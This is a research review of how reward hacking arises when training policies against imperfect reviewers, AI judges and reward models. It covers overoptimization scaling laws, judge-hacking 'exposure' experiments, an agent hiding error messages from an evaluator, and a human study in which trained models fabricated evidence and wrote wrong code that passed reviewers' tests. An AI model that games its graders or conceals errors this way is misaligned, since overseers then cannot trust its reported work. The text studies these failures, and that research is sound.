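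The assisted team in the worked example easily meets their condition for learning. Before training, it approves 95% of correct outputs and 24% of wrong ones, and training reduces the share of outputs that are wrong from 90% to 45%. But the 24% is an average over errors that the team usually rejects and errors that it nearly always accepts. Training shrinks the first group and enlarges the second, so by the end the team approves 54% of wrong outputs, even though it is no less careful than before.

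The effect of training therefore depends largely on whether the checker's mistakes are random or systematic. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect automatic verifiers, calls an error systematic if a feature of the answer triggers it, such as a keyword or layout. A policy can learn to include that feature, but it cannot learn to trigger random errors. Reviewers who never consider symbolic links, for example, are making a systematic error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports experiments in which systematic errors delayed training progress, made it plateau, or caused it to collapse, depending on the type of error.

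Stronger optimization can raise or lower the share of jointly missed errors. In the worked example, correct outputs have a five-point lead in approval over these errors. The lead has little effect at b = 0.25, but it matters more as b falls and drift is penalized less. The share of jointly missed errors peaks at about 25% when b is near 0.15, then falls to 15.5% at 0.05 and 0.3% at 0.01. If the lead is real and the policy can drift far enough to exploit it, optimization eventually favours correct outputs, as the optimists expect.

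An assistant can also eliminate that lead by wrongly objecting to correct outputs. Code that resolves symbolic links is longer than code that ignores them, so the assistant may raise more spurious objections to it. Suppose these objections cut the team's approval of correct outputs from 95% to 85%, below its 90% approval of jointly missed errors. Those errors then reach 27.2% at b = 0.25 and 98.7% at b = 0.01. The assistant's silence could have a similar effect if reviewers take it as reassurance and approve missed errors more readily, as the X-ray experiments suggest they might.

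The optimistic view holds where the two checkers share few blind spots, or where correct outputs continue to receive more approval than errors and training is strong enough to exploit the difference. Training is more likely to amplify errors that both checkers miss where correct outputs are scarce at the start and those errors receive nearly as much approval as correct outputs, or more. In the extreme case, the policy never gets a task right. As Rad and colleagues point out, this kind of training cannot reinforce an answer that the policy never produces, so it can only select among errors.

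### What the reward model adds

So far, the reward has been the team's own approval. In most pipelines, the reward is instead a reward model's prediction of that approval, and these predictions have their own errors.

One of these errors could undo part of the assistant's work. The team rejects the text-prefix check because the assistant pointed out /safedir_old. A standard reward model sees the prompt and the code but not the assistant's comment, so it has to learn to recognise the flaw without help. Suppose it scores subtle errors at 0.55, midway between their approval with and without the assistant. On the hard task, training then gives 48.5% correct outputs instead of 54.6%, and subtle errors, including some the team would have caught, make up 14.7% of outputs instead of 4.1%.

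In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how a reward model's errors build up under optimization. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

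The true score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the drift, these curves fit the true score:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly they erode. In the best-of-n curve, the true score peaks at d = α / 2β, and at twice that distance the policy is no better than when it started. Gains eroded more slowly with larger proxies, and more comparisons also improved the results. A drift penalty, much like stopping early, limited how far the policy went but did not improve the true score at a given distance.

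A later paper, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeats the set-up with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, treating a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth. The best achievable gain grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This pattern held when random noise flipped about a third of the labels. The noise did not favour any particular kind of answer, so the result does not cover systematic mistakes.

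Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. The experiments used GPT-4's preferences in place of ground truth.

Developers' remedies for a faulty reward model include ensembles and fresh labels, but neither corrects errors that the team itself misses. Ensembles, which Lambert lists, combine several reward models so that the quirks of one matter less. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh labels during training. Splitting a run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, should add β × d × log k to the final true score, though they did not test this.

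### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Rewards can come apart from goals for different reasons. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four.

*Regressional* Goodhart happens because selecting outputs with high scores also selects outputs whose scores are too high. In the simplest case, the score is the true value plus random noise. If the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real and half is noise. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the closest match to the worked example, where approval rates for each kind of output never change and training selects for approval whether or not it is deserved, although a blind spot, unlike random noise, does not average out.

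In the *extremal* form, optimization pushes the system into conditions where the earlier relationship between the proxy and the true score no longer holds. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better because that was true in its training data, and then keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues think this explains most of the decline in their true scores. Normally distributed noise alone could not explain it, because the true score would then rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. A team of reviewers could have the same problem if training produced code unlike anything they had learned to check.

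*Causal* Goodhart involves acting on something that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Careful programmers tend to write both safe code and thorough comments, so reviewers may come to trust well-commented code. A policy can add comments without making the code safer.

The *adversarial* form requires another agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant give the (possibly apocryphal) story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. Gao and colleagues did not expect this form in their experiments because their models were not capable enough, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that were. The exponential formula does not require an adversarial agent, and amplification can happen even with a policy that has no representation of its reviewers.

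These categories do not show how severe the damage is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when further optimization is useless for the true goal and strong when it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. Reward models may therefore be more worrying than the verdicts they are trained on. An approval rate cannot exceed 100%, but a reward model's score has no upper limit, so an odd output could in principle score far above any good one.

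### Reviewers who see only part of what happened

Reviewers may also approve a bad output because they never saw the evidence against it. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people, without AI assistance, judged a simulated robot hand from flat images. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the object and the viewer, which from that angle looked like grasping.

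*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about a single human evaluator who has no AI assistant and sees some record of what a policy did, such as a log. The evaluator forms beliefs about what happened and tends to prefer the record that suggests the better outcome. RLHF then trains the policy to maximise how good its work looks to the evaluator rather than how good it is.

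Let J be the true average value of a policy's work and J_obs the average value that the evaluator would estimate. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the work, counting zero whenever there is no overestimate, and let E⁻ be the average underestimate. By definition,

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

This generalizes the identity for approval and accuracy. When outputs are either right or wrong, E⁺ is the share that are wrong but approved, and E⁻ is the share that are right but rejected.

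Suppose one policy maximizes J_obs (how good it looks) but not J (how good it is), and another maximizes J but not J_obs. The first has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the second, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either the evaluator overestimates its work more, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, or underestimates it less, which they call *overjustification* because the policy does worse work to make a better impression. Both can happen at once.

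In the main example, an agent installs software while a human evaluator reads the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. When the log has no entry for one of the packages, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. If the evaluator rarely suspects hiding, the policy that looks best to them is to hide errors. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. A suspicious evaluator may assume that the agent did nothing, so the agent learns to produce a long log that the evaluator does not want to read.

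In an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the paper's authors, compared these behaviours to ways a child might clean a house. Sweeping dirt under the furniture is deceptive inflation. Taking a detour through the living room with the broom so that the parents will notice is overjustification. Emmons stressed that the definitions do not depend on what the agent is thinking. A policy can arrive at either behaviour by trial and error.

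The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same record, that comparison data is unlimited, and that training finds the best-looking policy. It applies only when that policy is not also the best one, and it does not indicate how large the errors will be.

Correcting for what the evaluator cannot see helps in some cases. Lang and colleagues ran four small simulations in which ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy. When they built the simulated evaluator's beliefs into the learning process, training found it in three of the four. In the remaining case, the evaluator's choices fit more than one set of goals, and collecting more comparisons would not have resolved the ambiguity.

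An AI assistant is a more direct remedy because it can change what the evaluator knows. It could read the whole log, notice the command that hides errors and report it. This would remove one source of overestimation, and hiding errors this way would no longer be rewarded. But the argument about E⁺ and E⁻ applies to any source of estimates, including a person and an assistant together, so it still applies to whatever neither of them can see.

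## Which undetected errors training finds, and how far they spread

Training cannot reinforce an answer that the policy never produces. Predicting which errors will become more common therefore requires knowing both which errors reviewers miss and how often the policy makes each kind of error before training.

Researchers have tested this with AI judges and automatic checks, which are practical to use in hundreds of training runs. None of the experiments below used human reviewers.

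### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues combine the two factors into a quantity they call *exposure*. For one kind of error,

exposure = N × p × m

where N is the number of answers the policy writes in each training step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that contain the error, and m is the judge's miss rate for it. Exposure is the number of wrong answers of that kind that the judge would reward in an average step at the start of training. Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. An error that appears in 2% of them and passes half the time has an exposure of about 2.6. An error that always passes but appears in only 0.1% has an exposure of about 0.26.

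Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure predicts what a policy learns to exploit. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems using GRPO, which reinforces answers that score above their group's average. An AI judge compared each answer with a reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward. A separate ground-truth check recorded which answers were correct.

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 crude errors, each a pattern of answer that contains no mathematical work but that some judges mark as correct. They measured each judge's miss rate for each pattern on 471 problems.

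On its own, the policy wrote such answers in only 19 of 174,760 samples, so exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted them all. The researchers therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by empty ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the doses rotated across three starting policies so that every pattern appeared once at each dose. A pattern could then start out rare in one run and common in another while its miss rate stayed the same.

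There were 36 main runs of 300 steps each, using seven judges. Three of the runs had no planted patterns. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test outputs that were wrong answers of that type and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs.

| Predictor | Runs in which it named the first exploited pattern |
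|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| Judge's miss rate alone | 6 of 12 |
| Starting frequency alone | 2 of 12 |

In five of these runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest miss rate nor the highest starting frequency.

A judge's overall accuracy was an even worse guide. One judge, a fine-tuned version of another, was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%). Yet on hard problems the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. Fine-tuning had made the judge better at grading real attempts but much more likely to accept some of the empty answers. It accepted one pattern on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on 13%.

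Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would start. Each pattern that was first to take off had earned a few hundred rewards by then, so a pattern with twice the exposure reached that point in about half the steps. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs.

Because the planted patterns had together replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, Lyu and colleagues ran another test with only two patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure predicted one pattern and either the miss rate or the starting frequency predicted the other. They recorded their predictions before training, and exposure predicted the correct pattern in all six runs.

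### After the first exploited error

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts less about what happens later. In six runs, including the follow-up experiments, a second pattern spread after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, the group's average reward is close to that pattern's acceptance rate, and only something accepted more often can beat it. Starting frequency therefore matters most early in training, while the miss rate matters more later, as long as the policy still produces the error.

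Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern outright. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. In the other two runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest miss rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as in the original run.

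An assistant that learns to flag one kind of error works somewhat like this rule. The experiment suggests that the benefit depends on which kind of error training finds next. If that kind is also common and easy to miss, flagging the first may only delay exploitation.

### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. The untrained policy had solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. The policy exploited a pattern in seven of the 12 runs on hard problems and in none of the runs on easy problems, even though some patterns in the easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4.

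The explanation lies in how GRPO scales its rewards. It takes eight answers to the same prompt, gives each a reward of 1 or 0, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*, which sets how strongly training pushes the policy towards it. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, the average is q, and an accepted answer has

advantage = (1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q) / 7) = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

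The factor 8/7 comes from estimating the standard deviation from a sample of eight. If the judge accepts only one answer in a group, that answer has an advantage of 2.5. If it accepts five of the eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of 0.7, and if it accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Early in training, the judges that the policy could exploit accepted 19–23% of answers to hard problems and 61–67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted empty answer therefore had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one.

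Difficulty can also change the direction of the push. An error sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and its average advantage is proportional to

(m − q) / √(q(1 − q))

This expression is positive only if the error passes more often than the average answer in its group. If the judge accepts a pattern half the time, training reinforces it on a hard problem with q = 0.21, where it does better than average, and makes it rarer on an easy problem with q = 0.64, where it does worse. Multiplying the expression by the pattern's starting frequency gives a corrected score that made slightly better predictions than exposure. Across 24 of the main runs, exposure ranked a randomly chosen exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, and the corrected score did so 99.3% of the time.

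This is the mechanism behind the hard task in the previous section, where errors the team missed became more common by displacing answers it usually rejected. Lyu and colleagues' comparison is imperfect because their hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources. But the judges' miss rates for the patterns were about the same on both sets, so the judges were not simply worse at grading hard problems.

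Harder tasks may also make policies attempt exploits more often. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, without training them, on text games with built-in loopholes. In most combinations of model and game, the model used the loopholes more often as the game got harder.

The order of the prompts can matter too. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 runs on coding tasks with built-in loopholes and no AI judge. Moving from easy tasks to hard ones made exploitation worse, perhaps because correct answers compete less with loopholes on hard tasks. With a better order of the same tasks, training could run nearly twice as long before half the policy's answers used a loophole.

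They also found that some policies that used the loopholes more often before training took longer to reach that halfway point than policies that used them less. The learning rate and the number of samples per prompt also affected the timing. Lyu and colleagues kept these settings fixed, so their evidence supports using exposure to rank errors within one training set-up, but not using exposure alone to compare different set-ups.

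### Errors that nobody planted

In the three runs without planting, the policy exploited none of the patterns within 300 steps. This may be reassuring about those patterns, since planting is artificial and most developers would notice if a quarter of their fine-tuning data were empty answers. But the policy hardly ever wrote such answers on its own, so the result may not hold for ordinary mistakes, which are far more common.

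In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on grade-school maths against AI judges that had no reference answer, with no planted flaws. Within tens of steps, most judges were accepting many more wrong solutions. In one pairing of policy and judge, the judge's acceptance rate on held-out questions rose from 57% to 91% over 150 steps, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Accuracy on held-out questions did not detectably improve in any of the 12 pairings.

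The solutions that fooled the judges looked like honest attempts. In one, every step is right until the last, which adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31. The starting policy in the pairing above got about three quarters of its training answers wrong, and the judge accepted roughly a quarter of those at the threshold Wang used to measure misses. Each training step therefore had about 13 wrong answers that the judge accepted out of 64, compared with less than 0.03 out of 256 for the unplanted patterns of Lyu and colleagues.

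The judge was not the only reason for the lack of progress. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 percentage points, but the 0.5-billion-parameter policy still showed no clear improvement. All the runs used a single task and no penalty for drift.

However, an undetected error does not always become more common, even when training often rewards it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes training on 250 Python tasks, with a few tests per task determining the reward and a much larger set serving as a check. Before training, the researcher sampled 16 programs per task and noted which passed the small set but failed the large one. These samples predicted well on which tasks training would later reward faulty programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Yet the share of such programs did not grow over 400 steps in any of the three model families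 tested, and it declined in one.

The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, so training seems to have kept existing errors without teaching the models to make more. A likely reason is that faulty programs that pass the tests earn the same reward as correct ones, so training favours neither. Only about half of the disputed programs were actually wrong, because the larger set of tests also had faults.

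### What carries over to new questions

Reviewers see only a small fraction of the prompts that a policy will eventually answer. How much harm one mistaken verdict does depends on what the policy learns from it. The policy might learn only that one answer to one question is acceptable, or it might learn something about every question of that kind.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested this in 814 runs with two policies, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The policies answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". An answer the judge accepted earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering earned more on average only when the judge would accept the answer more than half the time. Most of the judges were AI models without access to the correct answers.

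The effects of training on verdicts about single answers mostly did not carry over to new questions. After training, on the questions used in training, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the gap was only 3 points. The policy had memorised particular wrong answers that its judge accepted, which did not help it on other questions. Training on correct verdicts did not carry over much either. Even a policy trained with the answer key was no better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained model was when it sampled 32 answers and abstained if they disagreed.

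A judge's verdicts on a kind of question spread much further. The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that one of the policies answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of these answers. After training, the policy refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it could name before, but it still answered for nearly all present-day countries. When Yue and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it had not forgotten them.

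To check whether these twelve verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance copied the judges' verdicts on the training questions and changed only those twelve. The lenient grader below accepted as many answers as the answer key would, and the strict one accepted about a third of all answers.

| Verdicts on the twelve correct answers | Unseen former-state capitals refused, lenient grader | Unseen former-state capitals refused, strict grader |
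|---|---|---|
| All accepted | 5% | 31% |
| Four rejected | Not tested | 85% |
| Eight rejected | Not tested | 91% |
| All rejected | 90% | 97% |

With the lenient grader, changing 12 of 750 verdicts raised refusals from 5% to 90%. But the policy's overall refusal rate on ordinary test questions barely moved, so a developer watching that rate would not have noticed the increase.

The policy also refused former-state capitals more consistently than its judge did. The judges rejected these capitals more often than others but still accepted some, and the policy refused most of those too.

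A majority vote of five judges did not help. The vote was better than any single judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, but at the same strictness it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers. The two policies trained with it refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. The judges tended to reject the same correct answers, so outvoting one of them changed little. A more lenient vote would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance did not train a policy with it.

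### Whether wrongful acceptance spreads in the same way

The jump from 5% to 90% in the capitals experiment is not an estimate of how far missed errors spread, because the blind spot there is rejecting correct work, whereas a team's joint blind spot is accepting errors.

There is good reason to expect a difference on factual questions. A policy can easily apply "I don't know" to new questions because the same reply works for every question in a category. But a wrong capital fits only one country, so to benefit from a judge's mistakes on new questions, the policy would have to guess which wrong answer the judge would accept for each one.

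But many errors, unlike wrong capitals, can take the same form across tasks. Leaving out the step that resolves symbolic links is the same omission in every program that opens files, and a policy can repeat it as easily as it can repeat "I don't know". Yue and Vance found that mistaken verdicts of either kind spread when they correlated with something the policy could recognise in the question or in the form of its answer. They measured spread as the effect on new questions divided by the effect on training questions.

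| Mistake in the verdicts | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepting arbitrary wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Accepting wrong answers that one judge favours | 0.09 |
| Accepting wrong answers that all the judges favour | 0.26 |
| Accepting long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejecting right answers on a random half of each kind of question | 0.04 |
| Rejecting right answers on certain kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

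Wrongful acceptance of long answers spread almost as well as wrongful rejection of whole categories, because a policy can write long answers to any question. In one extreme case, a smaller policy trained without a drift penalty answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted. This happened in one of three such runs.

The figure of 0.26 may be the most relevant for teams. Wrong answers that all the judges accepted carried over nearly three times as well as those that only one judge favoured, though much of the difference came from the form of the answer and the kind of question. An error in a team's joint blind spot has also got past more than one checker. If people and their assistants share mistakes for similar reasons, the errors that assisted reviewers miss may be the ones that spread most easily. This is a conjecture, because Yue and Vance tested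 only AI judges.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Zhou had a 4-billion-parameter model judge its own answers to maths questions without a reference answer, and trained it on those verdicts in two rounds of 128 questions each. On 1,319 separate questions, the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Nobody had planted these undetected errors, and they spread to questions outside the training set.

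Low accuracy mattered here too. Zhou had kept it low by preventing the policy from reasoning step by step. When the policy could reason, it got about 84% of questions right, and the gap between approval and accuracy reached only 9 percentage points. Zhou estimates the risk in advance by multiplying the judge's miss rate by the policy's share of wrong answers, which is exposure calculated for all errors together. Outcomes varied even when the risk was high. With a policy from another model family, the judge's approval rate rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

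The results of Zhou and of Yue and Vance are compatible. A maths solution has many steps, so a policy can learn a general way of writing that makes mistakes harder to spot, while a reply of two or three words leaves little room for that. Yue and Vance also used a fairly strong drift penalty. Training changed 8–17% of the policies' answers to new questions with the penalty and 22–94% without it, so their low figures for wrongful acceptance might not hold if the penalty were weaker.

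The two kinds of mistake can also do different amounts of damage during training. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) examines agents that train on predicted outcomes, some of which are wrong. Correcting failures mispredicted as successes removed 72–90% of the error in the agents' advantages, while correcting successes mispredicted as failures removed 9–25%. False successes were also several times more common in that setting, though false failures were more common in another environment.

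Wrongful rejection can lead a coding policy to make errors that the team misses. Yue and Vance's policies could harmlessly decline to answer when a judge rejected their correct answers, but a coding policy has to produce a program. If an assistant's spurious objections to code that resolves symbolic links sway reviewers on even a dozen tasks, the policy could learn to avoid that step on every task that involves files.

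### Exposure to a team of reviewers

Exposure extends naturally to a reviewer with an AI assistant by replacing the judge's miss rate with the team's:

exposure to the team = N × p × team miss rate

The team's miss rate has to be specific to the kind of error.

The formula shows how an assistant could change which error training finds first. In every 100 outputs on the hard task from the previous section, an unassisted reviewer approves 13.5 with subtle errors that only the assistant can expose and 4.5 with jointly missed errors. With the assistant, the figures are 3 and 4.5. Obvious errors still get through more often, 14 times in every 100 outputs, but the team approves only 20% of them. That is below its average approval rate of 31%, so training makes them rarer. The team approves 90% of the jointly missed errors, and of the errors that training would reinforce, these now get through most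 often.

Extending this result from an AI judge to a review team is an inference. Lyu and colleagues tested fixed AI judges that scored every answer in training, while a team usually labels a sample of answers that is then used to train a reward model. The reward model generalises from those labels, so it could spread a mistaken verdict to new questions before the policy has learned anything from it. Reviewers can also change during a project. One who keeps seeing the same empty answer will probably become suspicious, and the team's miss rate for it will fall. This is less likely when the error is a missing line in a program that otherwise looks fine.

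## Experiments with human reviewers

Human reviewers may miss different errors from AI judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test with human reviewers, trained policies on rewards meant to resemble human approval. Reviewers without AI assistants then judged outputs from before and after training, and the researchers compared these verdicts with a ground-truth check.

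### Reading and programming, before and after training

The reading task used the QuALITY dataset. Each question concerned a passage that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The policy had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had settled which answer was correct, and the alternative was the wrong answer with the most votes. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

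Both starting policies had 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the policy separately with a task-specific reward model and a general one. The first was trained on human verdicts on arguments about the same kind of passage. The second was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter prompts and compare two chatbots' answers. For the programming task, they computed the reward with a simple automatic rule instead of a reward model.

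The reviewers for the reading task were 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question, with the passage on screen. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students reviewed the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. The interface blocked copying to stop them pasting the code into ChatGPT. Reviewers did not know which policy had written an output, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct verdicts.

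| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Mistaken verdicts, before and after | Miss rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward, reviewers of the trained reading policy did worse than chance. The miss rates cover only questions that both policies got wrong, which makes the comparison fairer.

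The other two columns give a rough measure of amplification. Approved outputs are either right or wrong, and mistaken verdicts either accept a wrong output or reject a right one. Adding the two rates therefore counts wrong but approved outputs twice and right outputs once, so

wrong but approved = (approval rate + rate of mistaken verdicts − accuracy) / 2

If accuracy did not change, wrong but approved outputs rose as a share of all outputs by about 11 percentage points on reading with the task-specific reward, 8 with the general reward, and 14 on programming. Each point of real improvement in accuracy would lower these estimates by half a point. The policies made more errors that reviewers accept, rather than such errors only becoming a larger share of those that remained.

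Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible or careless reviewers could explain the results. Between 71% and 90% of reviewers, depending on the setting, made more mistakes on the trained policy's outputs than on outputs from before training. The difference was statistically significant on the reading task (p = 0.003 for both rewards), but only just significant on the programming task (p = 0.049), which had ten reviewers. Reviewers also tried no less hard on the trained policy's outputs. Those on the reading task used their full three minutes both before and after the policy was trained, and those on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained policy's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

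On the reading task, both policies made up evidence, but reviewers found the trained policy's made-up evidence more convincing. One argument cited statistics on the economic benefits of free access to journals, and the reviewer accepted the wrong answer because of them. The starting policy sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which showed reviewers that something was wrong, while the trained policy argued more consistently. The trained policy also picked out real quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer, so even a reviewer who looked them up could be misled.

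### How wrong programs came to pass reviewers' tests

The programming experiment shows more clearly how a reviewing habit can lead to a fault in a policy. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that reviewers mostly judged programs by running a few simple tests. The reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they turned this habit into a rule. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were the ones that the most programs from the starting policy passed.

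The rule predicted human reviewers' verdicts about as well as another reviewer's verdict did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63 between two reviewers. Correctness predicted their verdicts less well, with a correlation of 0.49. A policy that learned to satisfy this rule could therefore gain approval without getting more problems right.

During the later evaluation, reviewers wrote new tests that had not been used in training. In the examples Wen and colleagues examined, the starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first of these tests, while the trained policy's wrong programs could pass all three to five. Programs that passed the reviewer's tests were not necessarily closer to correct. In one pair of wrong programs, only the trained policy's version passed all the reviewer's tests, but it passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting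 policy's version.

Training also made some familiar bugs rarer. Reviewers often began by looking for code that would crash on unusual inputs. One problem asks whether a ticket seller can give change to everyone in a queue. The starting policy's program looked up the previous two customers without checking that there were any, and reviewers rejected it easily. The trained policy's program was also wrong, but it made this check, so reviewers moved on to their own tests, and the program passed all five.

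The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated branching. In one case, reviewers found a missing condition in the starting policy's program by reading it. They could not follow the trained policy's program, so they relied on tests, which the policy had learned to do well on.

People's simple tests resemble the simple tests in the reward, so programs that pass one set will tend to pass the other. The policy therefore did not need to know anything about reviewers, though Wen and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to predict their tests. Training removed many programs that failed on easy inputs and mostly replaced them with wrong programs that work on easy inputs. The same replacement occurs in the hard task of the worked example, where correct outputs were scarce at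 the start.

An assistant that suggested large or awkward inputs might catch many of these programs, but Wen and colleagues did not test this.

### The control trained on correctness

Reinforcement learning might make policies more persuasive whatever the reward. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained policies on ground truth, rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. People then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions.

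This time accuracy improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the miss rate increased much less than with the original rewards, if at all. So the original increase came mainly from what the reward favoured, rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

The control is more convincing for programming than for reading. On the reading task, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, so the policy had no incentive to explain it well. Many of its explanations were unconvincing, which led reviewers to choose "not sure". The researchers counted that response as a rejection, so these explanations would have lowered the miss rate even if reviewers were no better at recognising errors. On programming, reviewers became more confident and better calibrated.

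### A critique of the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the training set-up may explain much of the result. When they reran the reading experiment, intending to build on it, reward again rose and accuracy fell slightly, but their trained policies each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original starting policy already answered B 88.5% of the time.

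Chandna and his co-authors found two likely reasons in the code. First, the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before showing it to the policy. When they asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the questions, it answered no in about 86–88% of cases. Second, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story, so they had almost no way to tell a true argument from a plausible but false one.

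Chandna and colleagues then ran a corrected version with the general reward. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could process longer texts, and had the policy reason before it answered. Measured reward rose as before, but this time accuracy also rose, from 49% to 72%.

Because they had changed several things at once, they did another run with the newer model and prompts but the original cuts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the missing text mattered. But there was no reward hacking, which they define here as measured reward rising while accuracy falls. This is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere that the missing text entirely explains the reward hacking, since the text was still missing in this run. The newer model or the new prompts must have made a difference too.

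Chandna and colleagues also define reward hacking more narrowly than what the human study measured. In that study, reviewers accepted more wrong answers while accuracy stayed about the same. A policy could become more persuasive in this way without meeting the narrower definition, and testing for this would require new human verdicts. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat any part of the human study and reran only one of the three training settings.

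The December 2025 version of the critique includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design and that they never prompted or fine-tuned a policy to deceive people, or rewarded it for doing so. They add that common training software also shortens long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They say they hid the story from the reward model to imitate reviewers who have too little time to check a long text.

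This fairly answers the suggestion that the team engineered deception, but it defends the setup's realism less convincingly. A reviewer in a hurry can still search the passage for a quotation, and the reviewers in the human study had the passage in front of them. Limits on reviewers' time also don't justify hiding most of the story from the policy. The original paper calls its training a standard pipeline without mentioning either restriction.

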